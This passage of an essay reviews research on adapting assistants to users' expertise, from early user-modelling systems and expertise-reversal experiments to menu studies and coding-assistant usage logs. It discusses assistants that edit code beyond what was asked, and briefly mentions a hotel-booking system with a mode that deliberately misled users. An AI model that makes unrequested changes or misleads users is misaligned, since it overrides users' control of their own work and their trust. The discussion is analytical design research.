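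The paperclip annoyed many people, but it offered tips without estimating how much each user knew. Its unpopularity is therefore better evidence against a poor uniform policy than against adapting to individuals. The public never got to try the full prototype, so the project provides no evidence that adapting would have gone better.

### When a stereotype should give way

Kobsa's survey recommends stereotypes for quick assessments of a user's knowledge where some errors are acceptable, as in a first session. *Users are individuals* (Rich, 1983) proposes starting with a general model, adding any information the system already has about the user, such as a job title, and then letting her start work. The model should come to describe her as an individual as she keeps using the system. Frequent users therefore get the most accurate models, and the program spends little effort on people who may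 never return. It also asks users few questions, which Rich favours partly because people aren't reliable sources of information about themselves.

Designers disagreed about how quickly a system should abandon a stereotype. Grundy kept a stereotype after a wrong prediction and lowered its rating. GUMS, a later system that Kobsa describes, dropped a stereotype as soon as the user contradicted any fact marked as definite in it, and replaced it with a more general one. Suppose an assistant has taken someone for an expert programmer and she asks what a loop is. Grundy's method would make the assistant slightly less confident that she is an expert, which is too slow a correction if she isn't one. GUMS's method could make it discard everything it had assumed about her from the expert stereotype, which is too drastic if she was asking on behalf of a student.

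Users could also read and change the model themselves in UM, Judy Kay's toolkit for building user models. The model belonged to the user, and Kay accepted that some people might "sabotage" theirs. Kobsa wanted users to be able to inspect their models and, if possible, switch them off. He doubted that inspection would always work, because a large model may consist mostly of trivial assumptions that are hard to put into ordinary English. Today's assistants can at least store their memories of a user as sentences. Kobsa also wanted users to know about the model because HAM-ANS, an experimental hotel booking system, had a mode that deliberately misled people to influence their choice of room.

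### Different explanations, same action

Nearly all these systems used information about a user to decide what to tell her. Grundy changed the substance of its answer by recommending different books to different people, but its task was always to recommend a book. TAILOR, AthosMail and the broadband system changed their explanations. The UNIX Consultant and Lumière were designed to infer what users meant or needed, but they mostly responded with advice that users could ignore. None of these systems had to decide whether to edit more of a user's work than she had asked them to.

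An example in Rich's 1983 paper comes closer. A customer asks about the price of a ticket to New York and then about the next plane. The clerk replies that the next one is full but there is still room on one at 8:04. Giving only the time of the next plane would have taken the question too literally. The clerk avoids this by knowing the customer's goal, and doesn't need to know how often he flies or how much he knows about airlines.

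Rich notes that the same customer might return tomorrow to meet someone arriving from New York, and would then expect a different answer. A profile that recorded him as wanting a seat would mislead the clerk. Rich therefore separates lasting facts about a person, such as his expertise, from short-lived ones, such as his current goal, and expects the two to need different methods. Grundy and KNOME modelled the lasting kind. In the opening example, the maintainer's expertise is a lasting fact, but her wish to have the loop left alone is short-lived, because a colleague is fixing it this week. Once the colleague has finished, she may be happy for the assistant to repair the next loop.

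## Instructional experiments: help that aids novices and hinders experts

The designers of TAILOR and KNOME expected experts and novices to need different explanations. Educational psychologists have tested this by varying how much guidance learners get. They found that guidance that helps beginners can hold back people who already know the material, which is called the expertise reversal effect. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues reviewed the early evidence in *The expertise reversal effect* (2003) and concluded that methods that work very well for inexperienced learners can stop working, or even do harm, as they gain experience.

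The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that "expertise" in these experiments means knowledge of a narrow task, not professional mastery. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, describes a study by Leahy and Sweller of primary school pupils learning to read a bus timetable. The researchers counted the pupils as novices at first and as relative experts two weeks later. For a coding assistant, the nearest comparison may be between someone opening a function for the first time and someone who has worked on it for two weeks.

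### Why guidance can get in the way

Cognitive load theory attributes the effect to the limits of working memory, which can handle only a little new information at once. People who know a subject get around this limit with schemas, organised knowledge in long-term memory that lets them treat many details as one thing. For example, a structural engineer looking at a diagram sees a supported beam where a student sees a line, two triangles and some arrows.

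In Kalyuga's account, knowledge and guidance both direct a person's next step. A novice with neither has to search by trial and error, which uses up the working memory he needs for learning. Guidance can stand in for the knowledge he lacks. An expert who gets a full explanation has to match each part of it with what she already knows, which takes effort and teaches her nothing. In the theory, this wasted effort is "extraneous load", as opposed to "intrinsic load", which comes from the difficulty of the material for that learner.

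Much of the evidence for this mechanism is indirect, because researchers usually measure load by asking people how hard a task felt. McNamara and colleagues offered another explanation in 1996. They found that readers who knew a subject learned more from a science text with fewer explanations, and suggested that the gaps made them think harder. If redundant explanations are the problem, an assistant can give experts shorter ones, but if experts benefit from working things out, leaving work for them helps only when they want to learn.

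### Worked examples against problem solving

In *When problem solving is superior to studying worked examples*, Chandler, Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) compared two ways of teaching technical trainees. Worked examples give trainees a lot of guidance by showing each step of a problem's solution, while problem solving requires them to find the steps themselves.

In the first experiment, 24 trainees learned to write programs for relay circuits, which use electrically operated switches. Some studied worked examples and others practised solving problems. Everyone had the same intensive training between stages, so the researchers could compare the two methods again once the trainees knew more. At first, the worked-example group did better by 0.90 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means its average member did better than about 82% of the other group. After the training, the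 lead was only 0.23 standard deviations.

The second experiment also had 24 trainees, who wrote equations describing when a circuit lets current through. They already knew something about the task, and worked examples gave them no advantage even at the start. After more training, the problem-solving group was ahead by 0.75.

Neither experiment shows the full reversal. In one, the advantage of worked examples shrank but didn't reverse, and in the other, worked examples never had an advantage. Kalyuga's review includes related experiments in which the advantage did reverse. The table gives the more guided method's lead in standard deviations, and negative values mean the less guided method did better.

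| Comparison | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples or problem solving (programs) | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Worked examples or problem solving (equations) | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Worked examples or free exploration (equations) | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Wiring diagram with or without explanatory text (finding faults) | 1.89 | −0.88 |

With only 24 people split evenly into groups, the margin of error on an effect size is about ±0.8, so the final lead of 0.75 for problem solving could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice as large. The pattern across experiments is more convincing than any single result.

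However, an important strength of the design is that it trains the same people, whereas many other studies compare different people, such as school pupils and university students, who differ in much more than their knowledge of the task. It also shows that the best help for a person can change within weeks, so an assistant that stored "novice" in a user profile in March could be giving the wrong help by April.

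### The pooled results

In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of 60 studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning & the Brain blog post for teachers, reports the main results. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while learners with a lot of prior knowledge did worse, by 0.428. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few studies covered primary schools.

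In a class with equal numbers of novices and experts, giving everyone high support instead of low would raise the average score by only about 0.04, because the novices' gains and the experts' losses nearly cancel. Giving each group the support that suits it would add another 0.21. A reader who saw only the class average could therefore conclude that support hardly matters.

In this rough calculation, sorting learners is worthwhile until the teacher puts about 46% of them in the wrong group. The limit was 25% in the earlier two-user example, where mistaking the maintainer for the beginner did three times as much harm as the reverse. In teaching, the two mistakes do similar harm. Sorting that is accurate enough for choosing lessons may therefore be too inaccurate for deciding whose code to change.

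Learning & the Brain doesn't mention any check for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often. This bias is a concern in this field because a small study usually finds a statistically reliable difference only if the difference it measures is large.

Kalyuga also reports that partial reversals, in which the method makes a reliable difference to one group but not the other, are more common than full ones. The evidence that experts need less help is therefore stronger than the evidence that help harms them. If extra help had no effect on experts, helping everyone would do little harm, and there would be less reason to tell users apart.

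### When more knowledge makes help more useful

Some experiments found no reversal, or one in the opposite direction. *Visualizations during arithmetic tasks hamper performance and increase cognitive load in 9-year-olds* compared visual aids with text and found no convincing sign that they affected the strongest and weakest pupils differently. The study did report a difference on one measure, but the strongest pupils had scored at least 9 out of 10 with either format and had little room to improve. *The influence of the order and congruency*, a study of learning from correct and faulty examples, suggests that some other null results may arise because researchers often divide a sample at its median score and call the halves novices and experts, even if everyone knows about the same amount.

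Learners may also need some knowledge before they can use help. *Training for Coherence Formation When Learning From Text and Picture* tested training that taught people to combine text and pictures. It improved recall only for those with enough prior knowledge, and did nothing for the rest or even hindered their learning. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites research in which worked examples were particularly good at teaching mathematical argument to students who already knew more. The beginner with the faulty loop could have this problem too, since only a more experienced programmer can use help such as "the loop's upper bound is off by one."

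Whether help is useful also depends on the difficulty of the task. Lee and colleagues taught chemistry pupils about gases with a simulation that showed temperature, pressure and volume as words and numbers, with or without pictures such as a burner. When the simulation covered two of these quantities at a time, the pictures helped pupils who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. When it covered all three, the pictures helped both groups. Someone who needs no help with an easy task may need it with a harder one in the same subject, so a single expertise level in a user profile is not enough to tell when they need help.

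### Adapting guidance during a lesson

A tutorial that adapts to what learners know has to measure it quickly. Kalyuga and Sweller did this by showing learners a problem briefly and asking for their first step. Given 3(x + 2) = 21, for example, a novice might write 3x + 6 = 21, while a practised learner might go straight to x = 5. In several subjects, scores on such tests correlated well with scores on traditional ones (up to 0.92), and some of the quick tests took only about a fifth of the time.

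Kalyuga and Sweller then built the test into an algebra tutorial for high school students. An initial test set each learner's level of guidance. Learners who passed further tests moved to stages with fewer worked-out steps, and those who didn't pass repeated their current stage. Learners who used the adaptive tutorial gained 0.46 standard deviations more knowledge than those who used a version that didn't adapt. A second adaptive tutorial, which also took account of how difficult learners found the tasks, had an advantage of 0.55 standard deviations.

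In these experiments, learners in the comparison groups either received tasks the tutorial had chosen for somebody else or worked through the full set. The first is a good control because it keeps the tasks the same and removes only the match to the learner. But neither group necessarily received the single level of guidance that best suited the class as a whole, and adapting tasks to each learner could have a smaller advantage over that.

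Kalyuga reports that letting learners choose their own guidance has had inconclusive or, more often, negative effects on learning. He argues that people can choose well only when they know enough about the subject. Beginners have the same difficulty with a setting that lets them choose how much guidance an AI assistant gives.

Learners may still have a role in choosing their tasks. In a 2006 experiment by Salden and colleagues, choosing tasks to suit each person beat a fixed sequence by 0.58 standard deviations, with no difference between a procedure the system controlled and one based on the learner's preferences. In a pilot study of dietetics training by Corbalan and colleagues, the computer picked a few suitable tasks and the learner chose one of them. Scores were 0.25 standard deviations higher than when the computer made the whole choice, and learners reported less load. An assistant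 could similarly offer the beginner two versions of the edit, one that only tidies the function and one that also corrects the totals. He could choose between them without already knowing about the bug.

### Learning styles and other traits

Unlike many traits that people have tried to adapt teaching to, prior knowledge does affect which teaching works best. The best-known failure is the theory of learning styles, which divides people into visual, auditory and other kinds of learner and recommends teaching each kind in its own style. Learning & the Brain calls the theory thoroughly debunked, citing a 2008 review by Pashler and colleagues.

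Matching teaching to learning style is worthwhile only if the best method differs between the groups. Visual learners would have to remember more from pictures, and auditory learners more from speech. If everyone learns the geography of Spain better from a map, sorting the class by style achieves nothing, even for pupils who say they prefer listening.

Psychologists have studied many other traits since the 1960s, but Kalyuga reports less consistent support for adapting to them than to prior knowledge. Researchers can define prior knowledge clearly, test it directly and increase it by training, while broader traits are harder to measure. *Who regulates?* compared lessons in which the system or the learner made the decisions, and did not find that the results depended on learners' skill at managing their own study. However, most participants were fairly skilled, and the questionnaire was not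 specific to digital learning. Prior knowledge made a difference to comprehension, but not to recall or to applying the material in new situations.

An assistant could easily fill a user profile with traits that resemble learning styles, such as "visual thinker" or "big-picture person". The theory of learning styles fails because people's preferences don't predict how they learn best. Similarly, a profile might not predict how broadly to read a user's next request, even if she agrees with every word of it. A preference she states about the work itself is different because it describes the result she wants. When the maintainer asks for formatting only, an edit that goes further is wrong even if it improves the code.

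### From lessons to finished work

Testing the reversal with an AI tutor would require learners with different amounts of knowledge. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested a tutor that asks questions to help people correct their own mistakes, but included only learners with little prior knowledge. These learners resolved 64% of their errors with the tutor's guidance. The paper suggests that detailed explanations may help more advanced learners but be too hard for novices, who may learn as much from seeing the correct answer. If so, assistants should not automatically give novices the longest explanations.

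Research on programming with language models comes closer to an assistant's usual job, because it can measure how well people do the work. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) describes mixed results. In some studies, people with more programming experience benefited more from the model, in others experience made no significant difference, and in one, experts did worse with AI. These results don't show a consistent pattern of help aiding novices and hindering experts that an assistant could rely on.

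Users can also need opposite kinds of help depending on whether they want to learn or to finish a task. An expert may learn more by solving a problem herself, but an engineer who needs a calculation by noon gains nothing from an assistant that leaves half of it to her. A beginner may learn little when an assistant fixes the loop in his program, but the program will produce the right totals.

Like most of the early systems, the teaching experiments varied only the guidance people received. They give some support for explaining the loop more fully to the beginner than to the maintainer, and in words the beginner can follow, but they don't show which of the two should get a fix they didn't ask for.

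The mechanism suggests why such a repair might bother the maintainer. She would have to reconcile it with what she knows about the invoices and her colleague's change, much as an expert learner has to reconcile a redundant explanation with what she already knows. Kalyuga expects redundant guidance to do the most harm when people can't avoid processing it. The maintainer can skip three paragraphs about loops, but she has to read every change to her code before she approves it. This is an analogy that would have to be tested by an experiment on unrequested edits.

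The successful tutorials also tested what people knew, while an assistant usually has to guess from the wording of a request. It could ask the beginner what he thinks the loop does, and his answer would probably reveal more about what he knows than his vocabulary does. But he came to get his function fixed. Asking whether he wants the totals corrected would take no longer and would tell the assistant what it needs to know.

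## Interface experiments: systems that adapt and systems the user adjusts

Asking the user a clarifying question settles only one request. For an assistant to keep reading instructions as loosely or literally as a user wants, either it must infer the user's preference and adapt, or the user must set that preference. Interface researchers have compared these two approaches in experiments, at first on menus and toolbars, where they could time people to the second.

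*User Modeling in Human–Computer Interaction* (Fischer, 2000) lists drawbacks of both approaches. People who use an adaptive system struggle to form a coherent picture of how it works and lose some control over it, and designers had few successful examples of such systems to copy. People who use an adjustable system stay in control, but they must do substantial work, including learning how to adjust it, and their versions can become incompatible with one another. A team whose members had each set up an assistant differently would have a mild form of this incompatibility, since an instruction that worked for one member might not work for the others.

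### Menus that rearrange themselves

In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere (2004) timed 27 students using three kinds of menu. Each menu had a top section with room for four items, and the rest were below. In the static menu, the top four items never changed. The adaptive menu moved items into the top section if the student had used them often or recently. In the adjustable menu, the top section started empty, and students could fill it by clicking arrows.

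The students repeated selections that an office administrator had made in Microsoft Word, with the commands relabeled as cities, drinks and occupations. They made the same 200 selections twice with each menu, and could change the adjustable menu between the two runs. On the second run they took an average of 307 seconds with the static menu, 319 with the adjustable menu and 332 with the adaptive menu.

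The adaptive menu was about 8% slower than the static one, a statistically reliable difference whatever order the students used the menus in. The adjustable menu was as fast as the static one for the 22 students who adjusted it to suit the task (301 seconds against 302). Four of the other five had used the adjustable menu first, before seeing a menu with useful items at the top. They apparently didn't see the benefit of adjusting it, though doing so was easy.

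The static menu was very hard to beat because the researchers had chosen its four items knowing which selections were coming. The adaptive menu began with the same four, so changing them could help only a little. It did better against the adjustable menu on the first run, when students had not yet adjusted that menu and it had nothing useful at the top. They took 354 seconds with the adaptive menu and 411 with the adjustable one. Findlater and McGrenere also describe an earlier experiment by Greenberg and Witten, in which an adaptive telephone directory was faster than a static one. As in the two-user example, the value of adapting depends on which uniform design it replaces.

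Students spent an average of 142 seconds adjusting the menu. Their times with it fell by 92 seconds between the two runs, while their times with the other menus fell by about 22 seconds through practice alone. Adjusting the menu therefore saved roughly 70 seconds per 200 selections, so the students would have needed about 400 selections to recover the time they spent on it. The administrator would take about eight weeks to make that many selections from those menus, and an occasional user might never recover the time.

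Fifteen students liked the adjustable menu best, eight the adaptive one and four the static one. Sixteen thought the adjustable menu was the most efficient, although it was never measurably faster than the static menu. People may therefore like a setting that doesn't improve their performance. Fifteen students found the adaptive menu the most frustrating, and only one chose the adjustable menu. Six complained that the adaptive menu was inconsistent, but others liked it because it was fast before they knew where things were. Adaptation might help newcomers most, but this experiment couldn't test that, since only one student claimed to be an expert computer user.

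Preferences were similar outside the laboratory. In a field study of Word 2000 by McGrenere and colleagues, 65% of participants preferred an adjustable interface and 15% preferred Word's own adaptive menus. But the adjustable interface contained only the functions each person had chosen, so some people may have preferred it because it had fewer functions.

### Accuracy and predictability

The adaptive menu sometimes had the wrong items at the top, and students couldn't always tell which items would be there. Either problem could have slowed them down. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) varied accuracy and predictability separately. They asked 23 people, all at least fairly experienced with software like Microsoft Office, to find and click a series of buttons in a modified version of Word. An extra toolbar held copies of eight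 buttons, while the originals stayed where they were.

The extra toolbar contained the button the person needed either 50% or 70% of the time. In the predictable versions it held the eight buttons the person had used most recently. In the unpredictable versions its contents changed at random, in a sequence the researchers had arranged to keep accuracy at the intended level. Everyone used all four versions and rated each from 1 to 7.

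| Toolbar | Time for the task (seconds) | Felt in control | Found it frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 | 3.19 | 4.23 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 | 4.27 | 2.55 |
| Predictable, 50% accurate | 199 | 4.41 | 3.50 |
| Predictable, 70% accurate | 177 | 5.05 | 2.73 |

Higher accuracy made people about 10% faster, but predictability had no measurable effect on speed. When the toolbar contained the button they needed, people clicked it there 86% of the time with the more accurate toolbar and 71% of the time with the less accurate one. Both accuracy and predictability made people feel more in control.

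Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and use. Instead, people found a random toolbar with 70% accuracy more useful and less frustrating than a predictable one with 50%. The random toolbar was about as unpredictable as a toolbar can be, so the result counts against rejecting adaptive systems merely because users can't foresee what they will do.

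However, a wrong guess caused these people little trouble. They glanced at the extra toolbar, didn't find the button and went to its usual place. Findlater and McGrenere's adaptive menu moved items instead of copying them, so the usual place could change. If an assistant offers to repair the maintainer's loop, she can ignore the offer, as she could the extra toolbar. If it repairs the loop without asking, she has to find and undo an unwanted change. The case for putting accuracy before predictability is much weaker in that case, and Gajos and colleagues conclude that a gain in one can't fully make up for a loss in the other.

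People also looked for reasons behind the random changes. Many assumed that the toolbar was trying to guess what they needed, even if they couldn't work out how. Language models can respond differently to the same request by chance, so users of a personalised assistant could easily mistake this variation for a judgement about them. The maintainer might start rewording her requests because she wrongly thinks the assistant has misjudged her.

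### A personalised assistant in a timed exam

Participants in the toolbar experiment knew which button they wanted, and the system could only help them reach it faster. Siyan and colleagues tested personalisation on people who needed help with the task itself. They recruited 16 users of the platform for the certification exam in which novices copied the questions. Each participant took two sets of eight questions, with ten minutes for each set. They used the platform's ordinary assistant for one set and a version that adapted its answers to their expertise for the other. A coin toss decided which version came first.

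The personalised version gave novices more detail, step-by-step directions and less jargon, and gave experts short, technical answers. Intermediates got something in between. The researchers worked out each person's expertise in advance from their role and experience, so the assistant didn't have to guess it from their wording. Three experts answered everything unaided, which left five novices, four intermediates and four experts.

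| Group | Ordinary assistant | Personalised assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (5) | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediates (4) | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Experts (4) | 68.3% | 74.2% |

These are average scores on the questions for which people consulted the assistant. Novices and experts did better with personalisation and intermediates did worse, but a few answers could account for these differences. If everyone had consulted the assistant on all eight questions, one more correct answer would have raised the average of a group of four by about 3 points. The experts' gain and the intermediates' loss would then equal about two answers each, and the novices' gain about three. If someone consulted it on fewer questions, each of their answers affected the average more.

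If we treat the answers as independent, the margin of error on each group's change is more than 20 points either way. An experiment would need roughly 130 people at each level of expertise to reliably detect a 6-point change. The scores could also have changed because people consulted the two versions on different questions, some harder than others.

People also used the answers differently. They said the ordinary assistant gave them the answer directly in 47% of cases, compared with 23% for the personalised one. The share of cases in which they said they had worked out the answer from the response rose from 18% to 35%, and guesses rose from 35% to 42%. Siyan and colleagues suggest that personalised responses may encourage deeper thinking. That would be welcome in a lesson, but someone with ten minutes for eight questions might prefer to be told the answer.

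Participants also rated how demanding the task was. With personalisation, they reported less time pressure (4.69 against 4.85 without it), less effort (4.38 against 4.53) and less physical demand (1.92 against 2.23), and they felt more successful. But mental demand rose from 5.00 to 5.31 and frustration from 3.69 to 3.84. With 13 people, a change of 0.31 could come from four of them moving their rating by one point while the rest kept theirs the same. None of the differences is larger than that, so we can't tell from these ratings whether personalisation made the exam easier or harder overall.

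Novices thought the ordinary assistant suited their expertise better, rating it 3.60 out of 5 against 3.00 for the personalised one. Experts favoured the personalised one, by 3.00 to 2.25. Siyan and colleagues think the personalised assistant's longer, slower answers may have overwhelmed novices who were short of time. They later showed four of the novices pairs of answers to questions the novices had asked, without a time limit. These novices found the personalised answer more helpful 79% of the time and easier to understand 86% of the time. The percentages match 11 and 12 out of 14 comparisons. The researchers used only questions on which the assistant had been helpful.

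If the explanation is right, the same novice wants short answers during an exam and long ones afterwards, and the assistant can't determine which to give from a correct profile of her expertise alone. Siyan and colleagues therefore want users to have controls such as a switch for response length. They also want users to be able to correct the expertise level in their profile, because two people with the same role and experience may know different things.

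The study had no condition in which everyone got the novice version, and none in which people got a version meant for someone else. Even a large improvement would therefore not have shown whether matching answers to expertise helped or the new instructions improved answers for everyone. The study also tested the style of the answers more than the assistant's latitude in interpreting instructions.

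### Assistants that start work unasked

Experiments with programmers have come closer to testing latitude by letting an assistant act without a request. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 18 programmers built small Python programs with three versions of an assistant based on GPT-4. The first responded only to prompts and to comments in the code. The second could also send messages and edit the code on its own initiative, for example when the programmer ran the program. The third did the same but showed a cursor where it was working and attached its messages to the relevant code.

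Programmers took 34.5 seconds on average to interpret each response from the version that waited for them, and less than 20 seconds with either of the others. They did not finish the tasks measurably sooner with those two versions. Shorter reading times can also mean people check less, and several participants worried that they no longer understood the code well enough to maintain it.

Programmers also found the more active versions more disruptive. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.56 for the version that waited, 4.61 for the one that acted without showing where, and 3.78 for the one with the cursor. Their awareness of what the assistant was doing was 6.56, 4.17 and 5.44 respectively. The cursor seems to have helped, but neither difference between the two active versions was statistically significant.

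Some disruptions happened because the assistant interpreted everyone's behaviour in the same way. It took comments and selected code as signs that a programmer wanted help, but one participant thought of comments as notes to herself, and others habitually selected code to focus on it. An assistant that learned each person's habits could plausibly have avoided these disruptions, since someone who had ignored three offers of help after writing comments would probably have ignored a fourth.

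Preferences also varied with the stage of the work. Programmers generally welcomed help with debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), but the assistant disrupted them most often while they were writing new code. Three participants liked getting feedback after their program had failed, but two didn't want it because they feared it would introduce more errors. Setting a single level of initiative for each person wouldn't account for these differences. Pu and colleagues suggest letting users specify what help they want at each stage.

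Professional developers responded in a similar way during ordinary work. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 of them for five days as they used an assistant that offered suggestions about code quality. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions made after a commit, when they had just saved a finished piece of work. They dismissed 62% of the suggestions made just after they had declined one of the assistant's edits.

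The designers took a declined edit as a sign that the assistant might have misunderstood, so they had it explain its reasoning or offer an alternative. If the maintainer declined an edit, it would more likely mean that she wanted less from the assistant. An assistant can't determine from a rejection alone whether to try something different or stop.

Developers in this study took 45 seconds on average to interpret the assistant's unprompted suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for responses they had asked for. Kuo and colleagues see this as evidence that well-timed suggestions fit developers' thinking. But developers may ask for help mainly with harder problems, and those responses would take longer to interpret even if the assistant had started the exchange.

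*Need Help?* (2024) reports an experiment with 65 students, each of whom used an ordinary chat assistant and one of three assistants that volunteered suggestions. Students completed more programming tasks and had a better experience with the assistants that volunteered suggestions. But these assistants could also see the student's code, and the ordinary one couldn't, so some of the benefit may have come from that access rather than from the unprompted suggestions.

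One of the three assistants was more persistent. It waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20, and made up to five at a time instead of three. Comparing it with the others is poorly suited to showing whether beginners tolerate more initiative than advanced programmers do, because only 9% of the students called themselves beginners. That is about six people, or two for each assistant. The field study is also poorly suited to this question, because its 15 developers were all professionals.

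The researchers also fixed the level of initiative in all three experiments. To test a chosen or inferred level, they could have one group work at their own levels and another at levels that suited other people. A third group would need to work at the single level that was best for everyone overall.

### Proposing a setting for the user to confirm

An assistant can combine the two approaches by inferring a preference and asking the user to confirm it. Findlater and McGrenere proposed this for menus, where the system would occasionally suggest adding items to the top section or removing them. They cite an earlier spreadsheet program by Thomas and Krogsœter in which such suggestions could motivate people to adapt the interface. They also cite an experiment by Jameson and Schwarzkopf that varied how much control people had over recommendations for a conference schedule, but its results were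 inconclusive.

Users who are willing to adjust a system themselves may still need this help. In *What role can adaptive support play in an adaptable system?*, Bunt, Conati and McGrenere (2004) simulated people customising an interface, found that some ways of customising it were more efficient than others, and used the results to suggest how a system could guide its users. People may also be more willing to adjust a system after seeing one adapt. Findlater's thesis, *Comparing static, adaptable, and adaptive menus* (2004), reports a possible trend in this direction, but the experiment was too small to detect a reliable effect.

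After the maintainer had undone two extra edits, the assistant could ask her, "Should I keep clean-ups in this project to formatting only?" If she agreed, the inferred preference would become an explicit setting she could see and change. Her answer would also show how far the preference applied, which her corrections alone couldn't.

Confirming a setting takes much less of her time than confirming every edit. If the burden of a question is 0.4 on the scale of the earlier two-user example, and one answer covers 20 requests, the question adds only 0.02 to each. Pu and colleagues found that programmers liked having a clear chance to approve or stop the assistant's work, but that the assistant also asked them to confirm trivial steps such as renaming a variable.

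A confirmed setting can still go out of date. One of their participants already turned GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, off when he wanted to focus and on when he needed inspiration, so he would need a setting he could change several times a day. The maintainer may also want to change hers once her colleague has finished with the loop, so the assistant could ask again when the project changes, or let the setting expire.

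Asking the beginner about formatting wouldn't help, because he doesn't yet know about his bug. The students who left their menus alone had a similar difficulty, while most of those who had already seen a useful arrangement managed well. The assistant could therefore wait until he had accepted the repair to his loop, then use it as an example when asking whether he wanted similar repairs proposed in future.

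## Usage logs: what assistants do for novices and experts

The three experiments on assistants that started work unasked had fewer than a hundred participants in total. Companies that run assistants have logs of millions of real sessions, in which people worked on their own tasks in their usual ways. These logs show how much an assistant does for people who seem to know more or less about a task. They are weaker evidence of how much it should do, because the assistant read each request in only one way, so there is no other reading to compare.

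### What users decide and what Claude decides

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

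Under this division, when a user asks an assistant to "clean up this function", whether to repair the loop that ends too soon is a planning decision, and how to rewrite the line that ends it is an execution decision. The maintainer and the beginner want different things when it comes to whether the loop is repaired, but perhaps neither has strong feelings about how the line is rewritten.

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which a Stanford lab studied Anthropic's usage data and found a similar pattern, with people setting the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations. This figure is close to the 70% but doesn't confirm it, because it counts conversations rather than decisions.

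Users also seem to step in when an agent is about to carry out a plan. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who publish their logs. Leaving planning mode was the agent's last action before 14.7% of user interruptions, but it made up only 0.1% of all agent actions. This is consistent with users wanting to keep control of planning decisions, but a finished plan is also a convenient place to stop.

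The averages don't measure whether users wanted this division of labour. Claude's decision to repair a loop unasked counts the same for the maintainer, who wanted to make that planning decision herself, as for the beginner, who was glad to leave it to Claude. A trivial choice of file name also counts as much as a decision to change the database.

### How much work a prompt sets off

Claude also rated each user's apparent domain expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant who has never used Python is an expert if she can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the case it gets wrong at month end.

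A typical prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and about 600 words of output. A typical prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output. Claude may give experts more latitude, but the difference could also arise because experts bring bigger jobs or used Claude Code more in later months, when its models were better.

Anthropic therefore used a regression, which estimates how much sessions at different levels of expertise differ when they are alike in other respects. It allowed for the kind of work, the estimated value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the family of model. The difference shrank to 9% more actions for each step up in expertise. There are four steps from novice to expert, so the total is

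1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41

If a novice's prompt leads to 5 actions, an expert's prompt in a comparable session would lead to about 7, not 12. Output rose by 13% per step, so if the assistant writes 600 words for a novice, it would write about 980 for an expert, not 3,200.

The smaller difference is the better guide to latitude because it compares more similar sessions. But even sessions that match on all these measures can contain very different prompts. If the maintainer writes "format the file, run the tests and open a pull request", Claude will take many actions while reading her literally. Experts are also rated as experts partly because they ask Claude to check things, and each check adds actions. The remaining 41% could therefore come entirely from fuller instructions, without any extra latitude.

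### A fixed goal and an open method

An expert can be exact about the goal of a task and still leave the method open, so an assistant should not read experts literally in every respect. The accountant's script must enforce her rules and no others, but she has never used Python and leaves the method open. Claude should therefore choose the software library without asking her, and keep all her rules even if relaxing one would make the code neater.

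The same person can therefore give an assistant different amounts of latitude over the goal and the method in a single request. The maintainer, for example, wants the function's behaviour left alone but may not care which tool fixes the indentation. The beginner has left his goal open too, so asking him about it would be more useful than asking about the method.

People may specify whichever parts of a task they know about. For the accountant, those are the accounting rules. For an expert programmer, they may include the method, because she knows that one way of writing a query will slow the whole system down. She would be annoyed by an assistant that chose the method itself whenever the user was an expert.

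The evidence that experts work this way is indirect. The 70% and 20% are averages over all users, and the accountant is an illustration. Anthropic also found that Claude took about 8 actions per prompt when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Long runs of work can therefore also come from users who leave much of the goal open, so we can't tell from the number of actions whether an expert had settled what she wanted or had trusted Claude to decide.

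### Expertise and success from the same transcript

Sessions with more expert users also ended better. In the table, a session "hit trouble" if the transcript contained evidence such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
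| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

The success rates are adjusted for the kind of work, the task's value and subject, the month, and whether the user worked in software. Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, and people with a working knowledge of the subject succeed almost as often as experts.

Success counts as verified only if a model judges from the transcript that the user achieved their goal and there is at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matches the work, or the user's explicit confirmation.

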